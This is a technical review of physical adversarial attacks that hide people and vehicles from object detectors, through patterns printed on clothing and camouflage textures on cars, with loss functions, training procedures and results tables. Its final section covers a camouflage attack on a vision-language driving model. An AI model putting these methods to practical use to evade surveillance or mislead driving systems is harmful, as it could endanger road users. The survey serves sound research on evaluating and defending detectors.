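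Saturation means that most values of the perturbation sit at the limit of the budget. This is normal for a good L-infinity attack. The fast gradient sign method puts every value there, and Poursaeed and colleagues saw GAP's patterns spread out to use the full budget at each pixel. Saturation is a problem when it happens before the generator has found a good pattern, because values at the limit are hard to move. With tanh and a budget of 10, a raw output of 1 gives a perturbation of 7.6, and a raw output of 3 gives 9.95. A small change to the raw output has about 40 times less effect at 3 than at 1. With clipping, a value beyond the limit has no gradient of its own. Hayes and Danezis increase the budget gradually, which probably reduces this risk.

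A low fooling rate can come from a weak generator or a tight budget, and results at several budgets help to tell which. GAP's picture-dependent noise fooled VGG-16 on 66.9%, 80.8% and 88.5% of pictures at budgets of 7, 10 and 13. The 2019 generators reached 95% or more at a budget of 7, so much better results were possible at that budget, although GAP's figures alone suggest that the budget was limiting the attack.

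A small training set can also limit a generator. When Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against ResNet-152, the fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 pictures to 73.2% with 2,000, 78.2% with 4,000, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, Hayes and Danezis fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation pictures, though the model was already wrong on about 6% without an attack. With 10,000 pictures, a fifth of the training set, the figure was 80.2%, close to the 85.1% for the full set. They concluded that the number of pictures has no significant effect, which fits their results for 10,000 pictures and above but is contradicted by their result for 50.

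Published comparisons rarely hold the training set constant. NAG used 10,000 ImageNet pictures for its main results, Hayes and Danezis used 40,000, the 2021 targeted generators used 50,000, and the 2019 generators used up to 1.2 million. NAG gained 3.9 points on ResNet-152 when its training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, which is more than the lead GAP's shared pattern had over the 2017 algorithm on VGG-19.

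## Making one pattern work on every person

The generators described so far attack image files. A printed pattern has to keep working as the cloth moves, against a detector that searches the whole picture for people. Huang and colleagues' Universal Physical Camouflage attack (UPC) tries to do this with one pattern for a whole category of objects.

### Why people are a hard category

Early physical attacks on detectors mostly used stop signs. A stop sign is flat, rigid and octagonal, so an attacker can calculate exactly where a sticker on it will appear in the picture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) note in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that people differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose. People also appear in many kinds of place, look different from the front and from behind, and have no consistent spot for a pattern.

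A print on clothing also bends. When the wearer turns or sits down, folds hide parts of the print and stretch others, and rotating or rescaling a flat picture does not reproduce this. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists deformation, changing light and the limits of cameras as reasons researchers have studied physical attacks less than digital ones.

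The detector makes the task harder still. YOLOv2, which Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the picture into cells 32 pixels wide and predicts five boxes for each cell. A 416 by 416 pixel picture therefore gives 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, and many of them may overlap the same person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this overlap protects the detector, because if an attack suppresses only the box with the highest score, the filter that removes duplicates keeps another one. The attacker therefore has to suppress every box that could stand for the person.

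### How UPC makes its pattern

Huang and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its weights. They trained the pattern, δ, on 200 pictures of people who varied in features such as hair colour and body size. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Update δ and pull it back to within a set distance of a chosen natural picture, which keeps it looking like an ordinary print.
2. For each training picture x, pick random transformations and make the altered picture x̂ = T_r(x + T_c(δ)).
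3. Run the detector on the altered pictures and measure the fooling rate.
4. Compute the losses and, from their gradients, the next update to δ.

Training stops when the fooling rate reaches 95% or after 2,000 rounds.

T_c changes only the pattern, to imitate the effect of cloth. It distorts the pattern slightly, shifts it a little and can crop out up to 30% of it. T_r changes the whole picture, to imitate a different camera position or light. It rotates the picture by up to 15 degrees, rescales it to between 0.25 and 1.25 times its size, and varies its brightness and contrast. The attacker optimises the average result over all these random changes, which is a case of expectation over transformations.

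For the first 100 rounds, the attack targets only the region proposal network, the first stage of Faster R-CNN. This network gives each proposal i a score s_i and box coordinates d_i. The loss, averaged over all proposals, is

L_rpn = mean of [ L(s_i, y_b) + s_i · ‖d_i − Δd_i‖₁ ].

Here L is a distance, y_b is the score that marks background, and Δd_i is a preset wrong position and shape. The first term pushes every score towards "background". The second pushes the boxes towards their preset wrong positions and shapes, and the factor s_i gives more weight to boxes that the detector scores highly. If two boxes are equally far from their presets and have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the higher-scoring box contributes nine times as much to this term.

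Once the detector has fewer good proposals left, the attack adds losses for the labels and box corrections of its second stage. Let C(p) be the label probabilities for proposal p, y the correct label, y′ the label the attacker wants, and R(p) the corrected box:

- L_cls = mean of C(p)_y over the top-scored proposals + mean cross-entropy of C(p) with y′ over all proposals that the detector could label correctly;
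- L_reg = sum of ‖R(p)_y − Δd‖₂ over the latter proposals.

The full problem is to minimise, on average over the altered pictures,

L_rpn + λ₁L_cls + λ₂L_reg + L_tv(δ),

with starting weights λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.1. For an untargeted attack, Huang and colleagues set y′ = y and maximise L_cls instead of minimising it. Taken literally, this would also reward a higher probability for the correct label, through the first term, so the change of sign presumably applies only to the second.

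The last term, L_tv, is the total variation loss, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern. A row of four pixels with the values 10, 200, 10, 200 contains three jumps of 190, while the row 10, 10, 200, 200 contains one. If a distant camera averages each pair of pixels into one, the first row becomes 105, 105 and loses its contrast, while the second becomes 10, 200 and keeps it.

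Papers give different reasons for using this loss. Huang and colleagues use it to reduce noise and make the pattern look more natural, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) also lists it among the ways to make an attack less conspicuous. Wu and colleagues use it because their program shrinks a high-resolution patch to fit each person, so some of the patch's pixels hardly ever affect the result. The loss makes those pixels similar to their neighbours. A smooth pattern is therefore not evidence that the attacker was trying to deceive human observers.

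### The virtual test

Huang and colleagues built a test set called AttackScenes to compare attacks under repeatable conditions. It has ten indoor and ten outdoor virtual scenes, each with three light levels and 18 cameras at different angles, heights and distances. This gives 20 × 18 × 3 = 1,080 pictures for each clothing scheme.

They report the share of pictures in which the detector labels the person correctly with a confidence of at least 0.5. They call this average precision, but it is a detection rate, not the average precision used in detection benchmarks. It also ignores how well the box fits. The attacks aimed at the labels "dog" and "bird", and a person labeled as a dog counts as a successful attack even though the detector still detected something there.

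The first number in each cell is for a Faster R-CNN built on the network VGG-16, the second for one built on ResNet-101:

| Clothing | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added pattern | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Ordinary camouflage clothing | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Natural pictures as patterns | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| UPC on three regions | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
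| UPC on seven regions | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| UPC on eight regions | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.56 |

The second and third rows are the controls. Military camouflage with a cap and goggles barely affects the detector, and natural pictures in place of the trained pattern also have little effect. The large falls in the last three rows therefore come from the optimisation.

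The placement of the regions probably matters more to the strength of the eight-region scheme than their number. Huang and colleagues credit the larger number of patterns, but number alone is a poor explanation, because on VGG-16 going from three regions to seven barely changes detection of a standing figure, while going from seven to eight lowers it by 0.30. They chose the regions using heatmaps that show which parts of a picture the detector responds to, and found that the face and hands still produced a response when the patterns covered less of the body.

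These are white-box results, with each pattern tested on the detector used to make it. The patterns were mostly much weaker against other detectors.

### What each component contributes

Huang and colleagues also ran UPC without some of its parts and retrained three earlier attacks for comparison. These are the detection rates for the VGG-16 version with eight patterned regions:

| Attack | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
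|---|---|---|---|
| Full UPC | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Cloth transformations, label loss only | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| All losses, no cloth transformations | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ShapeShifter (label loss only, no cloth transformations) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Patch method of Thys and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The cloth transformations contribute by far the most to the attack. Removing them raises the detection rate for a standing figure from 0.07 to 0.66, whereas removing the attacks on proposals and box positions, which leaves only the label loss, raises it to 0.18. The order is the same for the ResNet-101 version, with 0.11 for the full attack, 0.30 with only the label loss and 0.73 without the cloth transformations. Huang and colleagues write that the joint attack beats the label-only attack whether or not it includes the cloth transformations. This is inconsistent with their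 results, because the joint attack without the transformations leaves a detection rate of 0.66, far worse for the attacker than the 0.18 from the label-only attack with them. The joint attack does better when both attacks use the transformations or both omit them.

T_c also includes cropping, which imitates a partly hidden pattern. The experiment removes cropping and the distortions together, so it can't separate the benefit of simulating bending cloth from the benefit of simulating hidden parts.

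UPC's lead over earlier attacks is less certain than its lead over its own reduced versions. Huang and colleagues say they trained all methods in the same setup, but their appendix lists different transformations for each. The patch method was trained on people scaled to 0.8 to 1.2 times their original size, while UPC was trained on people scaled to 0.25 to 1.25 times. AttackScenes places cameras at several distances, so the wider range probably helped UPC.

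### UPC on real people and cars

For the physical test, Huang and colleagues put the same patterns on volunteers with different builds and clothes, and photographed them in six poses and five scenes. With eight regions, the VGG-16 detector found a standing person in 17% of the photographs and a person with raised hands in 35%, with the other poses in between. The rates for ResNet-101 ranged from 19% to 35%. Each rate appears to be based on 54 photographs, 18 at each of three light levels. Small differences between poses therefore mean little, since a single photograph changes a rate by nearly two percentage points.

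In the video test, volunteers changed posture as they walked towards the camera. Across six sets of frames, the detector labelled them correctly in 15% to 34% of frames, or 865 of 3,693 (23%) overall. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so this amounts to far fewer than 3,693 independent trials. Every set contained at least 37 correct frames, so a camera system that needs only one correct detection would have raised an alarm in all six. A system that needs a long unbroken run of detections might have missed the volunteers.

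The tests on people also show where the pattern fails:

- **Hidden regions.** In the virtual scenes, sitting hid parts of the trouser and shirt patterns, and detection rose to 0.46 on VGG-16. In the photographs it was only 0.22 for sitting, so the effect depends on what the pose and the furniture hide.
- **Darkness.** With three patterned regions, the VGG-16 detector found a standing figure in 64% of the darkest virtual pictures and 18% of the brightest. Huang and colleagues present this as a general weakness, but with eight regions ResNet-101 scored 0.10 in the dark and 0.13 in bright light.
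- **Distance and angle.** The detector found more people as they moved away from the camera or turned from it, because the camera captured the pattern less well.
- **Motion blur.** Blurred frames made the attack less effective.

To test a second category, Huang and colleagues put UPC patterns on two cars of different makes, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. The detector had recognised the plain cars in every picture. With the patterns on, it recognised a car in 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%). The photographs were taken from 8 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. Two cars seen from a limited range of angles are weak evidence that the patterns work on all cars.

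### Which score to push down

Thys and colleagues made a simpler object, a square of cardboard about 40 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body. Cardboard doesn't fold, so they needed no model of cloth. They minimised

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj,

where L_nps sums the distance of each pixel's colour from the nearest printable colour, L_tv is the total variation, and L_obj is the highest score that YOLOv2 gives to any box.

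YOLOv2 outputs two kinds of score, one for whether a box contains any object and one for each category. Thys and colleagues tried minimising each of them, and their product. They then measured how many of the people detected in the original pictures YOLOv2 still found:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
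| Trained to lower the object score | 26.5% |

Training a patch to lower the "person" score tends to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch trained to lower the product of the "person" and object scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering the object score alone avoids this.

The attack often failed when the patch was off-centre. This fits the training, in which the program always centred the patch on the person's bounding box. A printed version seemed to work on video as long as the person held it in the right position, but Thys and colleagues give no success rate.

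### Learning how a shirt moves

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed this kind of patch on a shirt and found that it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. For their own design, they measured how cloth moves by filming a person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracking the corners of its squares from frame to frame.

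A thin plate spline turns these measurements into a smooth movement of the whole print. For a point p with coordinates φ and ψ, the shift along one axis is

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

The first three terms move, stretch and tilt the print as a flat sheet. The sum adds bending around the measured corners p̂ᵢ. The program chooses the coefficients so that each corner moves as far as it did in the video. During training, it applies movements from 40 videos to the pattern, along with changes in scale, light and blur. It also converts screen colours to the colours that came out in print, so this method needs no separate printability loss.

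The new shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of physical video frames, compared with 37% for a version trained without the cloth model. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 47% and 26%. The cloth model added about 20 percentage points on both detectors, which supports the finding that cloth transformations matter most in UPC.

Xu and colleagues also tested their shirt on people and in places that did not appear in the training videos. Its success rate against YOLOv2 was 59%, compared with 64% indoors and 47% outdoors in the other tests, so the shirt didn't depend on the person who had worn the checkerboard. It worked well at angles up to 20 degrees and distances up to 4 metres, but much worse at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 metres, the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. Success fell to 32% when the wearer sat down.

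These rates are not comparable with UPC's because Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7, which makes an attack easier than UPC's threshold of 0.5 does.

### One pattern for several detectors

An attacker may not know which detector a camera uses, so one response is to train the same pattern against several. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of combining them. The first minimises the average loss. The second also adjusts a weight wᵢ for each detector:

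minimise over δ the maximum over w of Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/N‖² + λg(δ).

Here φᵢ is the loss for detector i, N is the number of detectors, the weights add up to 1, and g is the total variation. The maximisation moves weight to whichever detector the pattern currently fools least. A large γ keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the plain average, while γ = 0 puts all the weight on the hardest detector to fool.

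In digital tests, the average gave success rates of 60% against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. The adjustable weights changed these to 53% and 47%, raising the weaker result by 15 points and lowering the other by seven. Patterns trained for a single detector had reached 74% and 61%, so sharing a pattern across detectors weakens it, much as sharing it across pictures does.

Wu and colleagues went further with a patch trained on 10,000 pictures. Thys and colleagues lower only the highest box score in a picture, whereas this method works on all boxes at once, with the loss

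L_obj = average over pictures and transformations of Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²,

where Sᵢ is the score of box i and a positive score means a detection. Boxes with scores of 2, 0 and −3 contribute 9, 1 and 0. The square concentrates the effort on the boxes most likely to reveal the person, and the cutoff at −1 leaves alone those that the detector has already rejected. For several detectors, the attacker adds up the same loss over the boxes of all of them.

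The results are in average precision for the person category, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are right, over all confidence thresholds:

| Patch on each person | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50 with feature pyramid) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 |
| Trained on both detectors | 17.5 | 23.2 |

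The patch trained on both detectors was less effective against each of them than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. Training on multiple detectors therefore does not guarantee a stronger pattern, even against the detectors used in training.

The grey patch accounts for about half of the total fall on Faster R-CNN because it covers part of the person. Comparing an adversarial patch only with uncovered people therefore overstates the effect of its pattern, since the result includes the effect of covering the person.

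The person patch also impaired detection of other objects. On pictures from another collection, it lowered average precision for people from 83.3 to 5.5 and for buses from 82.9 to 13.5. A grey patch lowered these to 35.8 and 26.9. The loss targets the signs of any object in one type of detector, which may explain why the patch affects other categories.

### A texture that works wherever it is cut

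If a shirt has a single patch, a camera viewing it from the side sees only part of the patch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. Repeating the patch all over the cloth doesn't solve it, because the camera may see parts of several copies but no complete one.

Their solution is a texture in which every piece works as an attack. They first train a generator whose layers are all convolutional, so it applies the same filters at every position. A larger grid of random input numbers then produces a larger texture, and pieces cut from different places have the same statistical properties, so training needs only small pieces. Training minimises the detector's confidence and the texture's total variation, and an added term makes different inputs produce different textures, as the diversity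 loss does in NAG.

The second stage freezes the generator and searches for the best input. Hu and colleagues optimise a grid of 4 by 4 positions and treat its opposite edges as joined, so that a window leaving on the right re-enters on the left. At each step, the program cuts a 9 by 9 window from a random starting point and tests the resulting texture on pictures of people. The grid has to work from all 16 different starting points. Repeating the finished grid then gives a texture of any size without a weak seam.

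Hu and colleagues measured average precision for YOLOv2 on a scale where the original pictures score 1.000. The complete patch from Thys and colleagues lowered it to 0.352, but pieces cut at random from a tiling of that patch lowered it only to 0.827. Random pieces of the new texture lowered it to 0.362, almost as far as the complete patch did, without depending on the texture's position. The generator alone lowered it to 0.470 and joined edges alone to 0.664, so the generator contributes more.

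For the physical test, three people aged 21 to 26 wore the clothes and turned in a circle two metres from the camera. The score is the share of pictures in which the detector missed the person, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, a dress scored 0.893, a T-shirt 0.771 and a skirt 0.287, compared with 0.092 for clothes with random colours. The texture works wherever the tailor cuts it, as long as enough of it is visible. It almost always succeeded from the front and back but was weaker from the side, where the camera sees less cloth.

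In a comparison of detectors, the score was 0.743 on YOLOv2, 0.930 on Faster R-CNN and 0.855 on Mask R-CNN. It was 0.701 on YOLOv3, but Hu and colleagues halved the size of the pictures before giving them to that detector.

### Later clothing and current detectors

Hu and colleagues had avoided 3D models of clothing because existing techniques had difficulty reproducing how real cloth deforms. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) returned to 3D models and randomly deformed them during training. Clothes with the resulting pattern, AdvCaT, evaded Faster R-CNN 85.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% without the random deformations and zero for random camouflage. Modelling deformation also had a large effect in the experiments on UPC and the printed shirt.

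Moving people are harder to hide than people standing still. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% in static physical tests and 77% in dynamic ones. A success rate measured on posed photographs therefore probably overstates how well the same clothing hides a walking person.

Newer designs are also less weak when the wearer is seen from the side. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its clothing pattern from many small tiles optimised together, and reports success rates above 90% from most angles around the wearer. In the same test, the success rate of AdvCaT clothing varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

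That result dates from 2026, but a recent attack may have been tested on a much older detector. The 2023 clothing was tested against Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, and YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN all date from 2018 or earlier. Rates measured on these detectors can't be used to predict how one released in 2025 or 2026 will perform. Testers need to measure a current detector separately, on moving people seen from all sides, with plain clothing and an untrained print of the same size as controls.

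## Making one texture work on vehicles from every side

A car body is rigid, so an attacker who paints one doesn't need to model how cloth folds. But it is curved and glossy, and a camera can see it from any side. A vehicle also has more surface than a person. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) optimised textures for ten kinds of object in a simulator, with varying weather, camera paths and detectors. An attack counted as successful if it pushed average precision below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Attacks succeeded in 8 of 10 tests on buses, 4 of 8 on cars and 1 of 10 on pedestrians, where only the clothing could change. The researchers' explanation is that detectors recognise pedestrians largely by outline, which a surface pattern can't alter.

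For all average precision figures below, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

### How a texture gets its gradient

A 3D model of a car consists of a mesh, which is a shell of small flat faces, and a texture, which is a flat picture that supplies the colours. A UV map links each point on the shell to a position in the picture. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, set out the optimisation as follows:

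1. For a camera position φ, the renderer R works out which point of the texture each pixel of the car shows: UV(φ) = R(M, φ), where M is the mesh.
2. The program looks up the colours at those points in the texture T, which gives a picture of the car, I_M.
3. A mask S, equal to 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, places the car in a background I_B: I = S·I_M + (1 − S)·I_B.
4. The frozen detector processes I, and a loss measures how well it still finds the car. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to T and changes T to lower the loss.

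The backgrounds come from CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine. Liang and colleagues trained on 20,000 pictures from different angles and distances. This method is again expectation over transformations, but it varies the camera position instead of the distortion of the cloth.

The rendering must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass through every step between the loss and the texture. Ordinary rendering has abrupt jumps because a pixel shows either the car or the background. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) smooths these jumps with soft edges and partial transparency. It looks up colours with bilinear interpolation, which mixes the nearest texture points in proportion to how close they are. This lookup matters most when only the car's texture changes, not its shape.

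Consider one texture point on the left door, with a grey value of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an update that uses four camera views:

| View | Pixels that use the point | Gradient at the point |
|---|---|---|
| Left side, near | Two, with weights 0.75 and 0.5 and pixel gradients 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Front left, near | One, with weight 0.5 and pixel gradient −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Left side, far | None, because the few pixels fall on other points of the door | 0 |
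| Right side, near | None, because the car hides the door | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. With a step size of 0.1, the value falls from 0.50 to 0.4975. The first view alone would have lowered it to 0.46, and the second alone would have raised it to 0.53. Their gradients nearly cancel. The far view contributes nothing, even though nothing blocks the door from its camera.

### What the renderer reproduces

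Game engines such as Unreal do not supply gradients. CAMOU (2019) therefore trained a clone network to imitate the rendering and the detector together, so that the attacker could use the clone's gradients. A 2020 method used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *ACTIVE* that such approximations do not guarantee the best texture.

DAS (2021) and FCA (2022) obtained gradients directly from a neural mesh renderer. DAS covers part of the car, while FCA covers the whole body. Their renderer can't reproduce shadows and reflections from the surrounding scene, and Suryanto and colleagues measured what this costs. They optimised textures for an Audi E-Tron against the detector YOLOv3, then applied the same textures to the car in Unreal:

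| Texture | Average precision in the method's own pictures | Average precision in Unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | – | 99.6 |
| DAS | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 |

FCA lost most of its effect when moved from its own renderer, and Suryanto and colleagues observed that reflections hid much of its pattern. Results from that renderer are therefore poor evidence of how well FCA would work on a painted car.

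DTA (2022) renders the vehicle with a neural network that reproduces effects such as shadows much as a photorealistic renderer does. It repeats one pattern across the vehicle, but projects it too simply to fit curved surfaces well. ACTIVE keeps the learned renderer and adds triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three directions. It applies the pattern using the position and orientation of each piece of surface, so it needs no UV map. The roof gets its pattern mainly from above, and the doors get theirs mainly from the side.

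ACTIVE also has a new loss. For each box that overlaps the car closely enough, it multiplies the category score by the score for containing any object. The attack lowers the highest product over all categories, so relabeling the car as a truck doesn't count as success. The new loss contributed little. With DTA's loss, adding triplanar mapping and random changes of scale, brightness and contrast lowered average precision from 60.5 to 24.7. Switching to the new loss then lowered it only to 22.5. The transformations also mattered more than the choice of losses in the experiments on UPC.

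RAUCA (2024) added a network that extracts weather and light features from each scene, so that the rendered car matches its surroundings. In Liang and colleagues' tests in five kinds of weather and light, YOLOv3's average precision was 89.6 on the unaltered car, 63.5 with FCA, 40.2 with ACTIVE and 22.2 with RAUCA.

Phute and colleagues also tested RAUCA against the detector DETR, using a fixed raised camera and a random texture as a control. RAUCA lowered average precision to zero in all nine weather conditions. The random texture also lowered it to zero at night and in heavy fog, and to 10 at dusk. CAMOU and FCA lowered it to zero at dusk and at night, but the control shows that almost any busy texture would have come close. At clear noon, CAMOU, FCA and the random texture had no effect.

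### Uneven and conflicting gradients

The door example shows both problems that Liang and colleagues set out to solve. A distant car fills few pixels, so most of its texture points receive no gradient from that view. Gradients from different viewing angles can also push the same point in opposite directions.

They fill the gaps with gradient calibration. Each texture point without a gradient copies the gradient of the nearest point that has one, if that point is within a set radius. In the example, the door point would copy a neighbour's gradient in the far view. Increasing the radius strengthened the attack at first, then weakened it as gradients spread to parts of the texture where they didn't belong.

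For conflicts between views, they sort the views by loss, from highest to lowest, and keep the first gradient g₁ unchanged. From each later gradient they subtract the part that lies along the earlier ones. For two views this gives

g₂′ = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / ‖g₁‖²] g₁.

Suppose the texture has two points, and the gradients from two views are g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The correction changes g₂ to g₂′ = (0, 1). The plain average of g₁ and g₂ is (0.5, 0.5), and the corrected average, of g₁ and g₂′, is (1, 0.5). For a small step of size η, the plain average lowers the first view's loss by η and leaves the second's unchanged. The corrected average lowers the first by 2η but raises the second by 0.5η. When views conflict, the method thus favours the one where the attack is doing worst. It also prevents several near-identical views from outweighing one that is different. Liu and colleagues use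 a related projection when they optimise one texture against several detectors.

Average precision with and without each remedy was as follows. Liang and colleagues optimised the texture on YOLOv3 only:

| Remedy | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.8 | 41.0 |
| Conflict correction only | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gradient calibration only | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| Both | 2.2 | 14.6 |

Filling the gaps helped more than resolving the conflicts, but it made each step take 18% longer. The abstract reports an increase in attack success rate of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles. These figures are actually differences in the detector's average precision, which was 16.0 with RAUCA and 2.5 with the new method across distances, and 13.2 and 2.2 across angles. The version without either remedy was already slightly ahead of RAUCA, so the remedies themselves account for 9.6 points on YOLOv3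 and 26.4 on Faster R-CNN.

The average across angles also hides that the attack is weakest when the camera is level with the car. At that angle, average precision was 12.5 with the new texture and 38.7 with RAUCA. From 15 degrees upwards, it was zero with the new texture. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker result at level view to the tyres, which carry no camouflage and are visible from low down. At 60 degrees, YOLOv3 scored only 45.3 even on the unaltered car. A camera in another car is near road level, so the level result is a better guide than the average to how the texture would affect a driving system.

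### Separating paint from light

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique rebuilds an object from photographs as a large set of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, and its rendering is fast and differentiable. In the standard version, an ellipsoid's colour can depend on the viewing direction, so the optimisation can give the same spot one colour for a camera on the left and another for one on the right, which ordinary paint cannot reproduce.

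R-PGA avoids this by storing the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, metallic quality and the light falling on it. The attacker optimises only the colour, under many kinds of light. A second network adjusts the background so its lighting matches the car's.

R-PGA also trains more often on difficult views. It divides the camera positions and lighting conditions into bins and keeps a difficulty score for each. After using a bin, it replaces the bin's score with the average of the old score and the current loss. The probability of choosing a bin is proportional to the exponential of its score, so if there were only two bins, with scores of 2 and 0, R-PGA would choose the first 88% of the time. Xu and colleagues' adjustable weights similarly put more emphasis on detectors that are harder to fool.

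Lou and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss over all bins. The equivalence is exact only if every bin's score equals its current loss. In practice it is approximate, because each score averages in older losses and is updated only when the program chooses that bin.

In CARLA, R-PGA lowered average precision on YOLOv3 from 52.5 to 2.3, compared with 11.2 for RAUCA-E2E, a 2025 revision of RAUCA, and 12.1 for gradient calibration. The unaltered car's score was low, probably because three of the ten camera angles were 70 degrees or steeper. Each part of the method strengthened the attack. Averaged over six detectors, average precision was 6.8 with the full method, 9.7 without the focus on difficult views, 10.7 without the adjusted backgrounds and 12.6 without the separation of paint and light.

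### One vehicle or a whole category

A class-level texture has to work on different vehicles as well as from every side of each one. Liang and colleagues optimised and tested only on the Audi E-Tron in CARLA, and R-PGA reconstructs one particular car from pictures. A texture fitted to one car's UV map may not fit another car, because the part meant for a door can land on a wheel arch.

Suryanto and colleagues made the direct test. They used five simulated cars for the optimisation and another five, in different scenes, to test whether the texture carried over:

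| Texture | YOLOv3, first five cars | YOLOv3, five new cars | YOLOv7, five new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.7 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Random | 70.0 | 66.9 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 60.3 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| CAMOU | 59.2 | 60.2 | 82.7 |
| DTA | 33.3 | 32.2 | 59.4 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 22.6 | 41.6 |

On YOLOv3, ACTIVE was only three points weaker on the new cars and still scored 44 points below a random texture. This result supports a class-level claim much better than UPC's test on two real cars does. DTA's texture did equally well on both sets, although Suryanto and colleagues say it was optimised on a single vehicle. A repeated pattern may therefore work on other cars even if the attacker used only one to make it. On YOLOv3, CAMOU beat ordinary camouflage by only about one point on the first five cars and half a point on the new ones. On YOLOv7, it did 13 points worse than ordinary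 camouflage.

ACTIVE also lowered detection of trucks and buses more than the other textures did. But all these vehicles come from one simulator, which has a limited selection of vehicles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cites that limit as a reason to edit photographs of real vehicles instead.

### Driving models that answer in words

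In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) call a texture "universal" if it works whatever the user asks the model. A vision-language driving model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs text, such as a description of the road or a recommended manoeuvre. It has no detection score for an attacker to lower.

Kong and colleagues therefore attack the model's internal features. An encoder turns the picture into features, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. The loss compares the features of a picture of the ordinary car with those of the same picture with the car repainted. It selects the features that differ most and lowers their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction. The loss does not use the written instruction, so the texture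 is not tied to any particular one.

Training used 6,000 pictures from the CARLA driving simulator, at distances of 5 and 10 metres, from eight directions and three camera angles. Earlier attempts often failed at the lowest angle, 22.5 degrees, so training used it three times as often as each of the others. Cropping and enlarging the pictures also varied the car's apparent size.

The victim was Dolphins, a driving model that answers questions about traffic scenes. Kong and colleagues report these success rates:

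| Task | Random texture | RAUCA | New texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0% | 14% | 78% |
| Prediction | 0% | 40% | 56% |
| Perception | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| Average | 0% | 24% | 54% |

The feature loss alone reached an average of 45%. Sampling the low angle more often raised this to 50%, and varying the car's size raised it to 54%.

Two other measures compare the model's answers with those it gave for the unaltered car. Average word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.41 with the new texture, but it also fell to 0.60 with a random texture that caused no errors in the three tasks, so much of the drop reflects harmless changes in wording. A language model acting as judge separated the two textures more clearly, scoring the answers 8.2 out of 10 for the random texture and 4.3 for the new one.

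The results by distance are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues report success rates of 78% at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres. Any average of the two would be at least 56%, so the overall 54% must come from a different set of tests.

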